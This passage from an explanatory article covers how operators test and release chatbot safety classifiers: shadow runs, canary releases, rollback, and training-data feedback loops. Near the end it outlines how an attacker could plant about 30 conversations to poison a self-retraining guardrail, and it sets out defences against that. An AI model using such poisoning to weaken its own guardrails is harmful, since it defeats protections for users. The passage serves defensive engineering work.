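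Passing these tests doesn't show how a model will behave on live traffic. SESG's gambling update had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on hard harmless items. If it wrongly flagged ordinary conversations at the same rate, and 400 conversations in a million involved harmful gambling requests, there would be about 38 false alarms for every correct flag. The real false-positive rate should be lower because ordinary conversations are easier to classify, but the operator has to measure it.

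### Running silently beside the old model

To measure it safely, the operator can run the new model on live traffic while only the old one acts. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, calls this a shadow deployment. Both models see the same conversations, so reviewers can concentrate on the ones where they disagree. Here is an invented example with a million conversations:

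| | Conversations | Harmful in 200 read | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the old model flags | 4,000 | 4 | 80 | 3,920 |
| Only the new model flags | 1,000 | 60 | 300 | 700 |

The new model catches about 220 more harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 3,220 fewer harmless ones. Reviewers found this with only 400 readings. They still don't know either model's recall, because both may miss the same harm.

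OpenAI used live images to evaluate the classifier for child sexual abuse material that it released in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. Its flags would therefore be correct about twice as often. Results varied among partners, partly because the partners measured different things. At one company, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at another, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. An operator that adopts someone else's classifier should test it on its own traffic.

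A silent run can also reveal simple mistakes that no test set contains. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for faults, including repeated filler text. On its first silent run, the monitor flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, a false alarm it would have repeated every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. This is encouraging, but after only 26 days, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one day in nine.

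The release decision should also take speed and running cost into account. Anthropic's newer system for blocking dangerous requests, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screens all traffic with classifiers that need little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. It uses a fortieth of the compute of a simpler design and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute. A classifier that caught slightly more dangerous requests but refused ten times as many requests overall would be hard to justify for most products.

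### Gradual release and rollback

After the silent run, the operator can do a canary release, in which the new model acts on a small part of the traffic. This catches over-blocking quickly. With 10,000 conversations a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% means about 200 false flags a day instead of 100, while chance usually changes the daily count by only about ten.

Missed harm is much harder to detect. If 0.05% of conversations are harmful, the canary will receive about five harmful conversations each day. If the model's recall dropped from 80% to 40%, it would catch two of them instead of four, and nobody would notice the difference.

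The operator also needs to be able to return to the old model within minutes. That means keeping the old version, its threshold and its settings together, and agreeing in advance what would trigger the switch. Switching back reopens the gap the update was supposed to close, so if the harm is severe, any extra review that covered the gap before the update should resume.

Reviewers should draw a new random audit sample some weeks after release, because the old test sets cover harms that staff already knew about, and users may have changed how they phrase requests since the update. Reviewers can't use audit conversations to measure recall once those conversations become training examples, because the model has been trained on their labels.

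### When the model shapes its own training data

Each update changes the data available for the next one. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful gambling requests a month and the new model blocks 900 before the chatbot responds. If the operator collects training data only from unblocked conversations, these requests will seem to have fallen by 90%. The remaining 100 will also be unusual, and a model trained mainly on them could stop detecting the plain requests it used to block. Keeping blocked prompts and old examples prevents both problems. For a model that screens responses, the operator can also generate answers to some blocked prompts, without showing them to the user, so that reviewers have responses to label.

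Using the model's own flags as labels is worse. In the first example, only 29% of flags were correct. An operator that trained the next model on those flags without review would be labeling thousands of harmless conversations as harmful, and the next model would flag more conversations like them.

Synthetic examples can make the data too narrow. SESG expands about 30 real examples into 4,000, and for new categories it does this by imitating the real ones. If one kind of gambling makes up 5% of real cases, there is a 21% chance that 30 randomly chosen examples include none of it. The chance is higher if all 30 come from one bank. Using three language models varies the wording but can't supply a kind of gambling that nobody described. Staff can test for this problem by leaving one kind, such as sports betting, out of the examples and checking whether the retrained model still catches it.

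An attacker might also plant conversations so that the next update makes the guardrail accept something harmful or block a harmless subject. A system that retrained itself on any cluster of 30 similar conversations would be easy to manipulate, since one person can write 30 conversations in an afternoon. Ming and colleagues therefore require a person to confirm the evidence before a round begins, although this slows the system down. They haven't tested how well this check protects against deliberate manipulation.

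Staff can make such an attempt harder by requiring examples from several unrelated accounts and recording where each one came from. But staff confirm only the starting examples, and models write and check the thousands that follow. A person could read a random 100 of the 4,000 before training in an hour or two. If 3% of the labels were wrong, that person would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.
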